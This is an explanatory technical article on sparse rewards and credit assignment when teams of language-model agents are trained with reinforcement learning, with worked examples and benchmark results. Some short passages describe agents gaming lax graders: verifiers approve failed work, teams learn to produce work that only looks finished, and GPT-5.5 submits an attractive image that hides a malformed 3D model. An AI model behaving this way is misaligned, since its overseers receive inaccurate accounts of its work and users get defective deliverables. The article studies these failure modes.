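# Sparse rewards in collaborative AI systems, and whether dense per-step rewards fix them

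## How a team of AI agents learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Developers use it to train agents built on large language models, which write code, call tools and send messages, and to train teams of such agents that share a job. Often the only reward a team's trainer can trust is one based on whether the finished job succeeded. A reward given once, for the final result, is an *outcome reward*. On long professional jobs, where many things must go right for an attempt to succeed, nearly every attempt may score zero, and the reward is then *sparse*. The obvious remedy is a *dense per-step reward*, which scores every action.

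### A coder and a tester

A software team might consist of two language models, a coder and a tester. The coder receives a programming problem and writes a program. The tester reads the problem and the draft and writes unit tests, which are short checks that run the program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. The coder revises the program after seeing the results, and the two continue this exchange for several turns. At the end, a grader runs the final program against tests that neither agent has seen. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the drafts, messages or tests along the way.

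Researchers have built systems much like this team. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained a coder and a tester that refine their work over at most four rounds, stopping early if the code and tests agree. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single model that learns both jobs. The example's reward scheme is harsher than that of Zhao and colleagues' system, which gives a reward at every round and partial credit for a partly working program.

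### From a rollout to an update

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action. In a language model, the weights define this rule. The notation $\pi(a \mid h)$ means the probability that the policy picks action $a$ after history $h$, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far.

A *turn* is one complete action by one agent, such as a draft or a batch of tests. (Zhao and colleagues use the word for a whole round in which every agent acts.) A language model writes each turn as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a trainer could instead treat every token as a separate action. Compared with whole responses, tokens give the model fewer choices per decision but require a much longer chain of decisions. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues at Northeastern University trained pairs of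 small models to write and code together. They treated each whole response as one action, partly because a reward for a single token is often uninformative.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt, $h_0, a_0, r_0, h_1, a_1, r_1, \dots$, from the problem statement to the final grading. The *return* from turn $t$ is the reward still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

Here $H$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ is a discount factor from 0 to 1, where values below 1 make later rewards count for less. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) notes that $\gamma$ can be 1 when a job has a fixed end. For the coder and the tester, every $r_k$ except the last is zero, so with $\gamma = 1$ the return is the same at every turn. In a successful rollout, a useful test in turn 2 and a useless test in turn 6 both have a return of 1.

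What a trainer would like to know is how much a particular action helped. Let $V(h)$ be the average return from history $h$ under the current policy, and $Q(h,a)$ the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* is the difference:

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

Suppose the coder's draft fails on empty lists. In a quarter of rollouts, the tester writes a test for the empty list, and the team succeeds in 60% of those rollouts. In the rest, the tester writes another ordinary test, and the team succeeds in 20%. The average success rate is 30%, so the empty-list test has an advantage of +0.3 and the ordinary test has an advantage of −0.1.

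A *policy-gradient* method turns these numbers into learning. After each sampled action it changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A(h,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient at the end is the direction in which the weights must move to make action $a$ more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and a larger advantage moves them further.

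A simplified policy for the tester shows this happening. It has two scores, one for each kind of test, and the probability of each test is proportional to the exponential of its score. The step size is 1, which is far too big for real training but makes the example easy to follow. If the tester writes the empty-list test, that test's score rises by 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, the other score falls by the same amount, and the probability of the empty-list test goes from 25% to about 34%. If the tester writes the ordinary test instead, which has an advantage of −0.1, the probability of the better empty-list test still rises, to about 26%.

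Nobody knows the true advantages, so every algorithm has to estimate them. The oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, simply puts the return $G_t$ in place of the advantage. That points the right way on average but is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces the noise, and Amato notes that it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. One source of baselines is a *critic*, a second model that learns to estimate $V(h)$ during training and has no part in the team's work afterwards. With a critic $\hat V$, the estimated advantage of a turn is

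$$\hat A = r + \gamma \hat V(h') - \hat V(h)$$

where $h'$ is the history after the turn. If the critic puts the team's chances at 0.3 before the empty-list test and 0.6 after it, the turn gets +0.3 immediately, although it earned no reward. A good critic can thus extract a signal for each turn from a reward that comes only at the end. Getting a good one is the hard part.

### Comparing attempts within a group

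*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that does without the critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The critic in the standard method it replaced, PPO, is typically another model about as large as the policy, with the memory and computing bill to match. It is also difficult to train when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

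$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Suppose the coder and the tester attempt one problem four times and only the first attempt passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting their mean, 0.25, gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25 before the division. With outcome rewards, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the update makes all the tokens in the first attempt more likely and all those in the other three less likely.

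Now suppose all four programs fail. The mean reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and there is no update, even if one program was a single character away from working. Four successes also give no update, but that matters less.

Papers differ on dividing by the standard deviation, though the division matters less than it may seem. In the group with one success, the standard deviation is 0.43 and the scaled advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation and gets 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of rewards among the things that affect the estimate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a Singapore group unrelated to the Northeastern one, objected in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the division biases training by giving extra weight to questions the policy almost always gets right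 or almost always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact weight for large groups as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the question. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5%.

To fix this, the Singapore group drops the division and keeps the plain advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and the Northeastern group does the same for its teams. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a plain advantage is, up to a constant factor, the difference between an attempt's reward and the average reward of the other attempts. In the example, these differences are 1 and −⅓, which are 4/3 of the plain advantages.

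No choice of scaling helps the group of four zeros. Liu and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has no signal for improving a policy that cannot produce even one successful attempt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, in training with groups of eight, easy questions contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run and hard ones to 2.14. When a hard question did contribute, the scaling gave it about 17% more weight than an easy one. Hard questions therefore contributed less because their groups too rarely contained both successes and failures.

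### Several agents, one result

The standard model of a cooperative team is a game in which all agents share one reward. At each step, every agent acts on its own observations, the combined actions change the state of the task, and the team is rewarded for the result. No agent sees the whole state. The coder and the tester see each other's drafts but never the hidden tests, and neither can inspect how the other reached its choice. Amato gives the formal version, a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Its solution is a joint policy, made up of one policy per agent, each depending only on that agent's own history. The agents may run on separate models, or share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions.

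A *team reward* gives every agent the same reward for the joint result. The Northeastern researchers train this way, computing one advantage for each joint action and using it to update every agent. In the group of rollouts with one success, the coder and the tester both get an advantage of 0.75 for the rollout that passed, even if the tester contributed nothing to it.

Group comparison can mislead when agents work over several turns. Four rollouts start from the same problem, but by the second turn each has its own draft and tests in the prompt, so a higher reward may reflect a better position rather than a better action. When Zhao and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to a team of small, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the team's score on the programming benchmark CodeContests fell from 17.6% to 10.3%. They blame this problem for the drop. Their remedy is to sample four candidate actions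 from the same situation at every turn, compare them, and continue from the best. This requires a reward at each turn, because with only an outcome reward the trainer would have to play every candidate out to the end before comparing them.

A *local reward* goes to one agent for its own part. Zhao and colleagues add the two kinds together:

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

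The coder and tester share a team reward, which is the fraction of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is the pass rate of its own code, which is nearly the same quantity. The tester's local reward is the fraction of its tests that a known correct program passes. This penalizes wrong tests, but on its own it would be at its maximum even for tests so weak that any program passes them. Only the team reward encourages the tester to find bugs. The experiments use $\alpha = 1$ without further tuning.

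Local rewards can therefore change what a team settles on. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. Liu and colleagues at Northeastern illustrate the danger with a one-move game in which two agents each choose A or B. They divide the same team reward between the agents in two ways:

| Choices | Team reward | First division | Second division |
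|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 10 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| First A, second B | 7 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 6 |
| First B, second A | 7 | 4 and 3 | 6 and 1 |
| Both choose B | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under the first division, each agent does best by choosing A whatever its partner does, and the team gets 10. Under the second, an agent whose partner chooses A can get 6 instead of 5 by switching to B, so both choosing A is no longer an equilibrium. The equilibria are now the two outcomes in which the team gets 7, and a third in which both agents choose at random and the team gets 6 on average. The individual rewards add up to the team reward in every row, so checking the sums would not reveal the problem. This small game shows that the problem can arise, but not how often it does in training.

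The algorithms allow rewards for the coder and the tester at every turn. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a *process reward model*, a model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, supplies a reward for each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized rewards from that point on. One way of adding rewards, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged under stated conditions, but most per-step scores have no such guarantee. The open questions are whether rewards at every turn would help the coder and the tester reach working programs in fewer attempts, and whether the two would still be learning the same job.

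## What makes rewards sparse in professional team work

How much the coder and the tester can learn from their single reward of 1 or 0 depends on how often they succeed. A reward is *sparse* if it is zero, or otherwise uninformative, in nearly all the rollouts that the current policy produces. Because sparsity depends on the policy, one team can learn a lot from the same hidden tests that are useless to another.

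With group-relative training, where only mixed groups of successes and failures change the policy, the difference is easy to calculate. If each of eight rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

When a team's pass rate falls from 40% to 0.4%, the share of rollout groups that contain both passes and failures falls from 98% to 3%. At the lower rate, the trainer has to run about 250 rollouts for each success. Adding a critic does not help much, because a critic trained almost entirely on zeros learns to predict zero.

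A reward that is sparse for one model may not be sparse for the next. In March 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of a set of office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of a revised version in June 2026. At 43%, nearly every group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, but at 98%, about 85% of groups would be all successes. A pass/fail reward would then again provide little training signal, this time because the model has almost nothing left to fix.

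### Late, noisy and wrong rewards

Researchers often use "sparse" to mean something slightly different. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) applies the word to any reward that agents receive only at the end of a rollout, which is a *delayed* reward. The team that passes 40% of the time has a delayed reward, because nothing arrives before the last turn, but its reward isn't sparse. A reward can also be sparse without being delayed, as it would be if the trainer immediately rewarded the tester for exposing a bug that only one test in a thousand exposes.

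A *noisy* reward depends partly on chance. Suppose a faulty grading server flips the verdict in 10% of rollouts. About 86% of the reported passes are real for the team that passes 40% of the time, but only about 3.5% are real for the team that passes 0.4% of the time. A sparse reward therefore needs a much more accurate grader than a plentiful reward does.

A *mis-specified* reward consistently reinforces the wrong behavior. If the hidden tests don't include an empty list, the coder will get full marks for a program that crashes on one, and more rollouts will not average out the error. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, an adaptation of the office benchmark TheAgentCompany, warns that some of the original scorers use string matching and so reject correct answers over small formatting differences. When every score is zero, a trainer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the team failed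 the task or the grader rejected correct work.

### Work judged only when it is finished

Half a floor plan is of little use to a client, and many graders judge only finished work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reviewers compare the AI's final deliverable with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, giving no credit for intermediate work.

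The best acceptance rate at the benchmark's launch was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, working with a second agent that reviews each draft as a demanding client would. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise from October 2025 to July 2026 and gives the new rate as 16.1%. If every project were equally hard, the chance that eight attempts at one project all fail would have dropped from 82% to 25%. Projects vary in difficulty, so the true share of all-failure groups is higher, but it has clearly fallen.

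Agents can also improve a lot while still receiving zero reward. When even the best agents had acceptance rates near zero, Scale Labs had reviewers compare pairs of AI deliverables for completeness and quality. Newer models consistently ranked above older ones, even though the acceptance rate barely reflected the improvement.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a team. It gives two coding agents different features to add to the same codebase. Each agent sees only its own assignment, works in its own copy of the code and can message the other. At the end, the graders merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. A small model first resolves trivial conflicts such as formatting, but if the changes still conflict, both agents fail. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of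 a single agent that did both jobs. Those models are no longer the strongest, so the rate is better evidence about the kind of task than about how the best current pair would score.

TheAgentCompany awards partial credit. Inspect Evals reports two scores per task, a pass if the agent meets every checkpoint and a fractional score based on the checkpoints it meets. In its published table of 34 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 met every checkpoint on 4, none on 13, and some on the other 17. A pass/fail reward would treat those 17 the same as the 13 where it met none. The checkpoints make the reward less sparse but no less delayed, because the scorer doesn't run until the agent submits its work.

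Few benchmarks of professional work explicitly grade intermediate steps. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Liu and Chen at Northeastern) compared 13 other benchmarks of professional or office work. Three explicitly grade intermediate steps, six do so in some limited way and four do not. DeliverBench itself has 11 projects, such as a financing deal and a drug safety report, divided into 150 subtasks. Experts wrote criteria for every subtask and for the final package. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists another exception, MultiAgentBench, which scores a team's milestones and coordination as well as the outcome.

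| Benchmark | Who does the work | What earns credit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A worker agent and a critic agent | Final deliverable only | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% of projects |
| CooperBench | Two coding agents | Final merged code only | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: about 25% of tasks |
| TheAgentCompany | One agent in a simulated company | Checkpoints, with a full pass only if the agent meets all of them | Claude Haiku 4.5: full pass on 4 of 34 tasks |
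| DeliverBench | One agent with simulated clients | Every subtask, and the final package | Claude Opus 5: 65.0 out of 100 for the package |

### Fifteen turns that must all be right

The wait for a reward at the end of a job matters more because teams often fail to earn it. One bad part can make a job fail even when the rest is fine. Among the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed in the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. Even when a grader awards partial credit, one fault may erase the credit for everything else. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark with a weighted list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", and a submission that fails any blocker scores zero.

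Suppose a job takes 15 turns, every turn must be right, and each is right with probability $q$ whatever happened before. The team succeeds with probability $q^{15}$:

| Reliability per turn | Success on the whole job | Rollouts per success | Chance that all eight in a group fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 21% | 5 | 16% |
| 80% | 3.5% | 28 | 75% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 211 | 96% |

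Outcome-only training can hardly distinguish a fairly competent team, which gets seven turns in ten right, from a team that gets nothing right. Outcome rewards also give little sign that such a team is improving. Raising the reliability of each turn from 70% to 73% nearly doubles the success rate, to 0.9%, but 93% of groups still contain only failures. For half the groups to contain a success, each turn has to be about 85% reliable.

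*Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of product for an agent that must finish in the fewest possible turns. The agent's chance of doing so is the chance that it picks the expert's next action, multiplied by its chance of finishing on time from there. The paper notes that this recursion multiplies from turn to turn instead of adding each turn's reward, as the usual recursion for values does.

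Teams succeed more often on real jobs than the formula suggests, because they can repair mistakes and because some jobs are easier than others. If a team makes a mistake in 30% of turns but later repairs half of those mistakes, its effective reliability is 85% per turn, and its success rate rises from 0.5% to about 9%. If turns are 90% reliable on half the jobs and 50% reliable on the rest, the average is still 70%, but the team succeeds on about 10% of jobs. Nearly all of those successes come from the easier jobs, so rewards remain sparse on the harder ones, where the team has the most to learn.

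A trainer also cannot tell how many fragile steps a job has from its length. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates do not fall as jobs take humans longer. Models still cannot do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can do some jobs in minutes that take a person hours.

The sparsity of a project's reward depends partly on how the grader combines subtask scores. Claude Opus 5, the best system on DeliverBench, passes 50% of subtasks at a threshold of 90 points, and an average project has about 14 subtasks. If a trainer rewarded only projects in which every subtask passed, and passes were independent, about one rollout in 16,000 would receive any reward. Liu and colleagues instead score the DeliverBench package out of 100, and the same system averages 65.0. This kind of reward can distinguish a mediocre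 rollout from a poor one, but 13 domain experts had to reconstruct the 11 projects and help define good work for each.

### Requirements that someone else holds

In many professional jobs, the worker does not start with all the requirements. A client knows the budget and a colleague knows which database is out of date, but they might not mention it unless someone asks. A team that doesn't ask can do excellent work on the wrong task and score zero.

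*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds this difficulty into a three-agent team. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit anything. An executor edits the files but receives only a short brief and whatever the planner passes on. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the result. The team passes a task only if its work meets every check in an automatic grader. The best full team, with Claude Opus 4.7 in all three roles, passed 37.8% of tasks, compared with 35.6% for the same model working alone with full access.

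Much of the information was lost in the handoff from planner to executor. Across 792 runs on 15 tasks, 79% of the critical terms in the requirements appeared in the planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the executor's tool inputs or outputs. The 24% is a lower bound on what reached the executor, since it counts only terms in the tool record. Still, a planner that passes on the right fact often gets the same zero reward as one that omits it.

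Even a very good question may have a tiny advantage. Suppose asking the client about the file format raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Success becomes ten times as likely, but the question's advantage is only about 0.009 if the agent rarely asks it. The trainer would need hundreds of rollouts to detect that it helped.

Many benchmarks leave out one cause of sparse rewards, hidden requirements that an agent has to learn from a client. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the Index's tasks, and those of two similar benchmarks, as well defined and relatively self-contained. In DeliverBench, simulated clients answer the agent's requests and comment on the files it submits. ColBench also has hidden requirements, which the agent learns about by questioning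 a simulated colleague, but it grades the work only at the end. Even without such conversations, agents may not know the standard they have to meet. *OfficeTown* (2026) describes 406 office tasks with 4,836 grading criteria, about 12 per task, and the agent sees none of the criteria at the start.

### The price of one number

The calculations so far leave out the money and time that rollouts take. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allows up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs decides each verdict by a majority vote of three evaluators. The benchmark is designed for testing, but a trainer who copied its procedure for one group of eight rollouts could spend $400 to $1,200 on running the agents and would need 24 human judgements. If all eight rollouts failed, they would produce no update. At the 0.5% success rate of the 70%-reliable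 team, one success would take around 211 rollouts, or up to 211 days of machine time, though many could run in parallel. Every agent on the team would receive the same reward for that success, so the reward would not show what each agent contributed.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge, a cheaper alternative to human evaluators, that opens and inspects both deliverables. The Center tuned it until its acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate, but it accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where humans accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that should have produced the picture was malformed, which an evaluator could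 discover only by opening the 3D file.

Approving failed work is especially damaging when success is rare. Kim and colleagues found that TeamBench's verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic grader. If such a verifier were used to reward a team that succeeds 0.5% of the time, about 99% of the rewards would go to failed work, even if the verifier approved every good submission. (If missing verdicts count as non-approvals, the 49% falls to 22% and the 99% to 98%.) The reward would no longer be sparse, but the team would mostly learn to produce work that looks finished.

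### Whether the task itself is sparse

In *Generative World Models of Tasks*, a workshop paper about robot soccer, Hill (2025) argues that focusing on reward treats only a symptom of *task sparsity*: success requires such a long and specific sequence of coordinated subtasks that agents will almost never find it by chance. In a three-a-side match, one player may have to win the ball, beat a defender and pass to a teammate who is already moving into space. If three players each choose among five actions for 20 steps, there are $5^{60}$, or about $10^{42}$, joint sequences, and hardly any contain such an attack. Hill argues that rewarding players for getting closer to the goal does not teach them to pass, create space or defend. Hill proposes building the subtasks into the training environment, perhaps with a language model to plan them, and withdrawing this help as the agents learn.

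Hill supports the argument with a review of soccer papers from 2024 and reports no new experiment. The strongest example is HS-MARL, in which a planner breaks scoring a goal into getting the ball, moving to a shooting position and shooting. Separate policies learn the subgoals, and its developers reported better performance from fewer samples. But a policy can learn to get the ball only if training includes a signal that it has succeeded. HS-MARL therefore looks more like a way of choosing which steps to reward than an alternative to denser rewards. Hill also accepts that rewards for possessing the ball or moving towards it can be effective.

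The argument treats two problems as one, but they need different remedies. In the 15-turn example, the team gets each turn right 70% of the time but rarely gets all 15 right in one rollout. Denser rewards can help a lot here. If the trainer could sample eight attempts at a single turn and score each one, 94% of the groups would contain both successes and failures, compared with 4% for the whole job. Suppose instead that the job depends on testing an empty list, and the tester does this once in a thousand attempts. Even a perfect, immediate reward would have nothing to reinforce in 99% of groups. Hill is right about that case. The tester first needs a demonstration, a hint or an easier problem.

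Hu and colleagues provide some evidence on the first case. They split expert solutions to planning tasks into single turns and gave a model a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action and 0 for anything else. Their model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a 70% success rate on long tasks and outperformed baselines of up to 14 billion parameters that had not been trained for the purpose. This is a good result for dense rewards, but the expert solutions also supplied the starting position for each training example, so the model could practise a late turn without first getting all the earlier ones right. In ordinary rollouts, a team that gets each turn right 70% of the time reaches turn 15 without a mistake only 0.7% of the time. The method also assumes that each task has one shortest solution, and the study trained a single agent.

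Bui and colleagues used no expert solutions. They ranked pairs of rollouts by final reward, learned a reward for each step from the rankings, and outperformed their baselines in simulated battles and robot control, both with several agents. So denser rewards can help even when nobody has specified the subtasks. But their basic ranking rule still needs final rewards that differ. If two rollouts both score zero, it ranks the first in the pair higher, which gives no information about which was better. They also tried using a language model to rank rollouts by other features, which could separate two failures if its judgements were good.

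Unlike Hill's soccer players, language models start out having already learned to write code, ask questions and divide up work, at least in the sense that they sometimes do these things. Khatua and colleagues saw pairs of agents on CooperBench divide roles, divide the code and negotiate. These behaviours often led to success, but they were rare. Khatua and colleagues suggest that reinforcing success on the benchmark might make them more common, which is plausible for a pair that succeeds a quarter of the time. For a weaker pair, someone would have to recognise a useful negotiation in a failed rollout and reward it.

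Rewarding a team for each good part of a project may not produce a good final result. All seven systems that Liu and colleagues tested on DeliverBench scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. In one case, a closing memo and a task register gave conflicting accounts of what was holding up the project, and rewarding each document separately would not have caught the contradiction. The two scores use different criteria, so the gap doesn't only measure how well the parts fit together.

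## Which agent deserves the credit

Rewards at every turn would show the coder and the tester sooner how the job is going, but not which of them is responsible. Suppose a grader runs the current program after each round and gives both agents the fraction of hidden tests it passes as their reward. Over four rounds, the coder raises the pass rate from 20% to 90% while the tester sends only empty messages. Although the reward is immediate and dense, both agents receive the same high scores, so the trainer reinforces the tester's empty messages along with the coder's good work.

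Over many rollouts the mistake partly corrects itself. When the coder does badly, the trainer discourages the same empty messages, and if they really make no difference, the two effects cancel. A team reward therefore pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but its partners' behavior adds a lot of noise, which grows with the size of the team. If the result is the sum of $n$ independent and equally variable contributions, a trainer needs about $n$ times as many rollouts to detect one agent's effect from the team reward as from that agent's own contribution. That means about twice as many for the coder and the tester, and 20 times as many for a team of twenty.

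Working out which turn and which agent caused a result is called *credit assignment*. The ideas for dividing credit among agents are older than language models, and they lead to different splits in some simple cases.

### Difference rewards and Shapley values

A *difference reward* compares the team's result with the result it would have had if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$, such as sending an empty message:

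$$D_i = R(a_1, \dots, a_i, \dots, a_n) - R(a_1, \dots, c_i, \dots, a_n)$$

The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so it is a baseline. If the agent switches to another action while its partners' actions stay fixed, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that such signals remove the variation due to teammates while preserving the team's policy gradient.

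Difference rewards also avoid the problem in the Northeastern group's game, where a bad division of the team reward removed the best equilibrium. If B is the default choice and both agents choose A, each agent's difference reward is 10 − 7 = 3. An agent that switched to B would lower its own reward to 0, so both choosing A is still an equilibrium. The two rewards add up to 6 rather than 10, but training doesn't require them to sum to the team reward.

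The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, does divide the whole result. Let $v(S)$ be the result when only the agents in the set $S$ work and the rest take their default actions. Imagine that the agents join the job one at a time, and credit each with the change in the result when it joins. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \big[v(P_\sigma \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\sigma)\big]$$

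The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\sigma$ in which the $n$ agents can join, and $P_\sigma$ is the set of agents that join before agent $i$ in that order. In a purely theoretical paper, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose this rule for teams of language models. They favor it because the credits add up to the team's result, agents with the same effect get the same credit, and an agent with no effect gets none.

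The two rules give different answers when both agents do their part and the team succeeds:

| | The job needs both agents | Either agent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Result if both work | 1 | 1 |
| Result if only one works | 0 | 1 |
| Team reward for each agent | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward for each agent | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value for each agent | ½ | ½ |

If the task needs both agents, the one that joins second adds all of the success, and each agent is second in one of the two possible orders. If either agent can do the task alone, all of the success comes from whichever joins first.

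If the job needs both agents, each rule reinforces both of them when it succeeds. One rule gives twice as much credit as the other, but this hardly matters after normalization. Dividing credit among agents does not fix sparsity, though, because when one agent fails, the other gets no credit for good work under either rule. If each agent independently does its part in 10% of rollouts, a tester that does its part still gets no credit nine times out of ten.

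When either agent can do the job alone, difference rewards stop reinforcing work that the partner has already covered. If the coder succeeds alone in 90% of rollouts, the tester's work earns only 0.1 on average, so any larger penalty for working would make idling the better choice. Idling is sensible if a second attempt wastes money, but a team that needs a backup will lose it. Shapley values give an agent ½ for working and 0 for idling, so both agents keep working and duplicating each other. Yang and colleagues' claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit is true of difference rewards, but it is true of Shapley values only when many agents duplicate the same work.

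An agent trained on Shapley values can also learn the wrong job. With two agents, half of an agent's credit depends on how well its action would work if its partner did nothing. Suppose the coder alone succeeds 50% of the time. The tester can either write tests, which raise the team's success rate to 100% but achieve nothing without the coder, or rewrite the program, which succeeds 80% of the time with the coder and 60% without. The difference rewards are 0.5 for testing and 0.3 for rewriting, so they correctly favor testing. The Shapley values are 0.25 for testing and 0.45 for rewriting, so a tester trained on them would learn to do the coder's job instead of testing.

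Dividing credit fairly with Shapley values also takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs the result for every possible subset of the team, which is 4 results for a pair and 1,024 for ten agents. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders in which agents could join the team instead. Twenty orders of ten agents would take up to 200 runs, though a run can reuse the original transcript up to the missing agent's first turn. Difference rewards need one extra run per agent.

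Yang and colleagues use Shapley values only for successful rollouts, because a failed one leaves no reward to divide. This loses some information. If the coder would have succeeded alone but the tester's wrong test led it astray, the coder's Shapley value is +½ and the tester's is −½. If no smaller part of the team would have succeeded either, all the values are zero.

### Removing an agent and trying again

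Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply the difference reward to pairs of small models that solve maths problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, then a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, works as follows:

1. For each problem, the pair produces four rollouts.
2. The Solver answers the same problem four more times without seeing any of the Thinker's reasoning.
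3. The Thinker's credit for each rollout is the pair's result minus the result of one of the solo answers.
4. The trainer rescales this credit using running averages and compares it with the other three in the group.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's result with its solo result. The pair's result counts for more if the Thinker has recently been helpful. The method requires four extra Solver answers per problem, which doubles the Solver's work.

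Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result does not bias the Thinker's update, provided the solo answer is independent of what the Thinker wrote. But because of this independence, the solo answers give no information about which of the Thinker's messages was best. Suppose the Thinker writes four messages and all four paired rollouts succeed, while two of the solo answers are right and two are wrong. The Thinker's credits are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the trainer favors two of the messages only because of luck in the solo answers. Ordinary GRPO would make no update here. It compares rollouts of the same problem, which already cancels out the Solver's average solo performance. Li and colleagues prove that CCPO can reduce noise relative to a reward with no baseline, but not relative to the group average that GRPO uses.

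The results are correspondingly modest. CCPO beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons overall. On the benchmark MATH500, it won by 1.0 to 2.2 points with all four models that Li and colleagues trained with GRPO. With 500 problems, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. On a smaller benchmark, AMC23, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.5 points lower with CCPO than with a shared reward. Under a different training algorithm, another model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with a shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once, did not use equal amounts of computing for the two methods, and advise caution about small differences.

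Removing the Thinker from pairs trained with CCPO lowered scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points, which shows that the Solver was using the Thinker's reasoning. But the test did not include pairs trained with a shared reward, so it does not show that CCPO made the Thinker more useful than a shared reward would have.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams with more agents. A planner divides a question into subtasks and gives them to workers, which can search the web or run code. A single model plays all the roles. After a rollout, SHARP hides one worker's contribution, obtains a new final answer, and credits the worker with the difference between the two results. It does this for every worker. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Each agent's total reward is then

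$$0.9 \times \text{team result} + 0.9 \times \text{own credit} + 0.1 \times \text{quality of tool calls}$$

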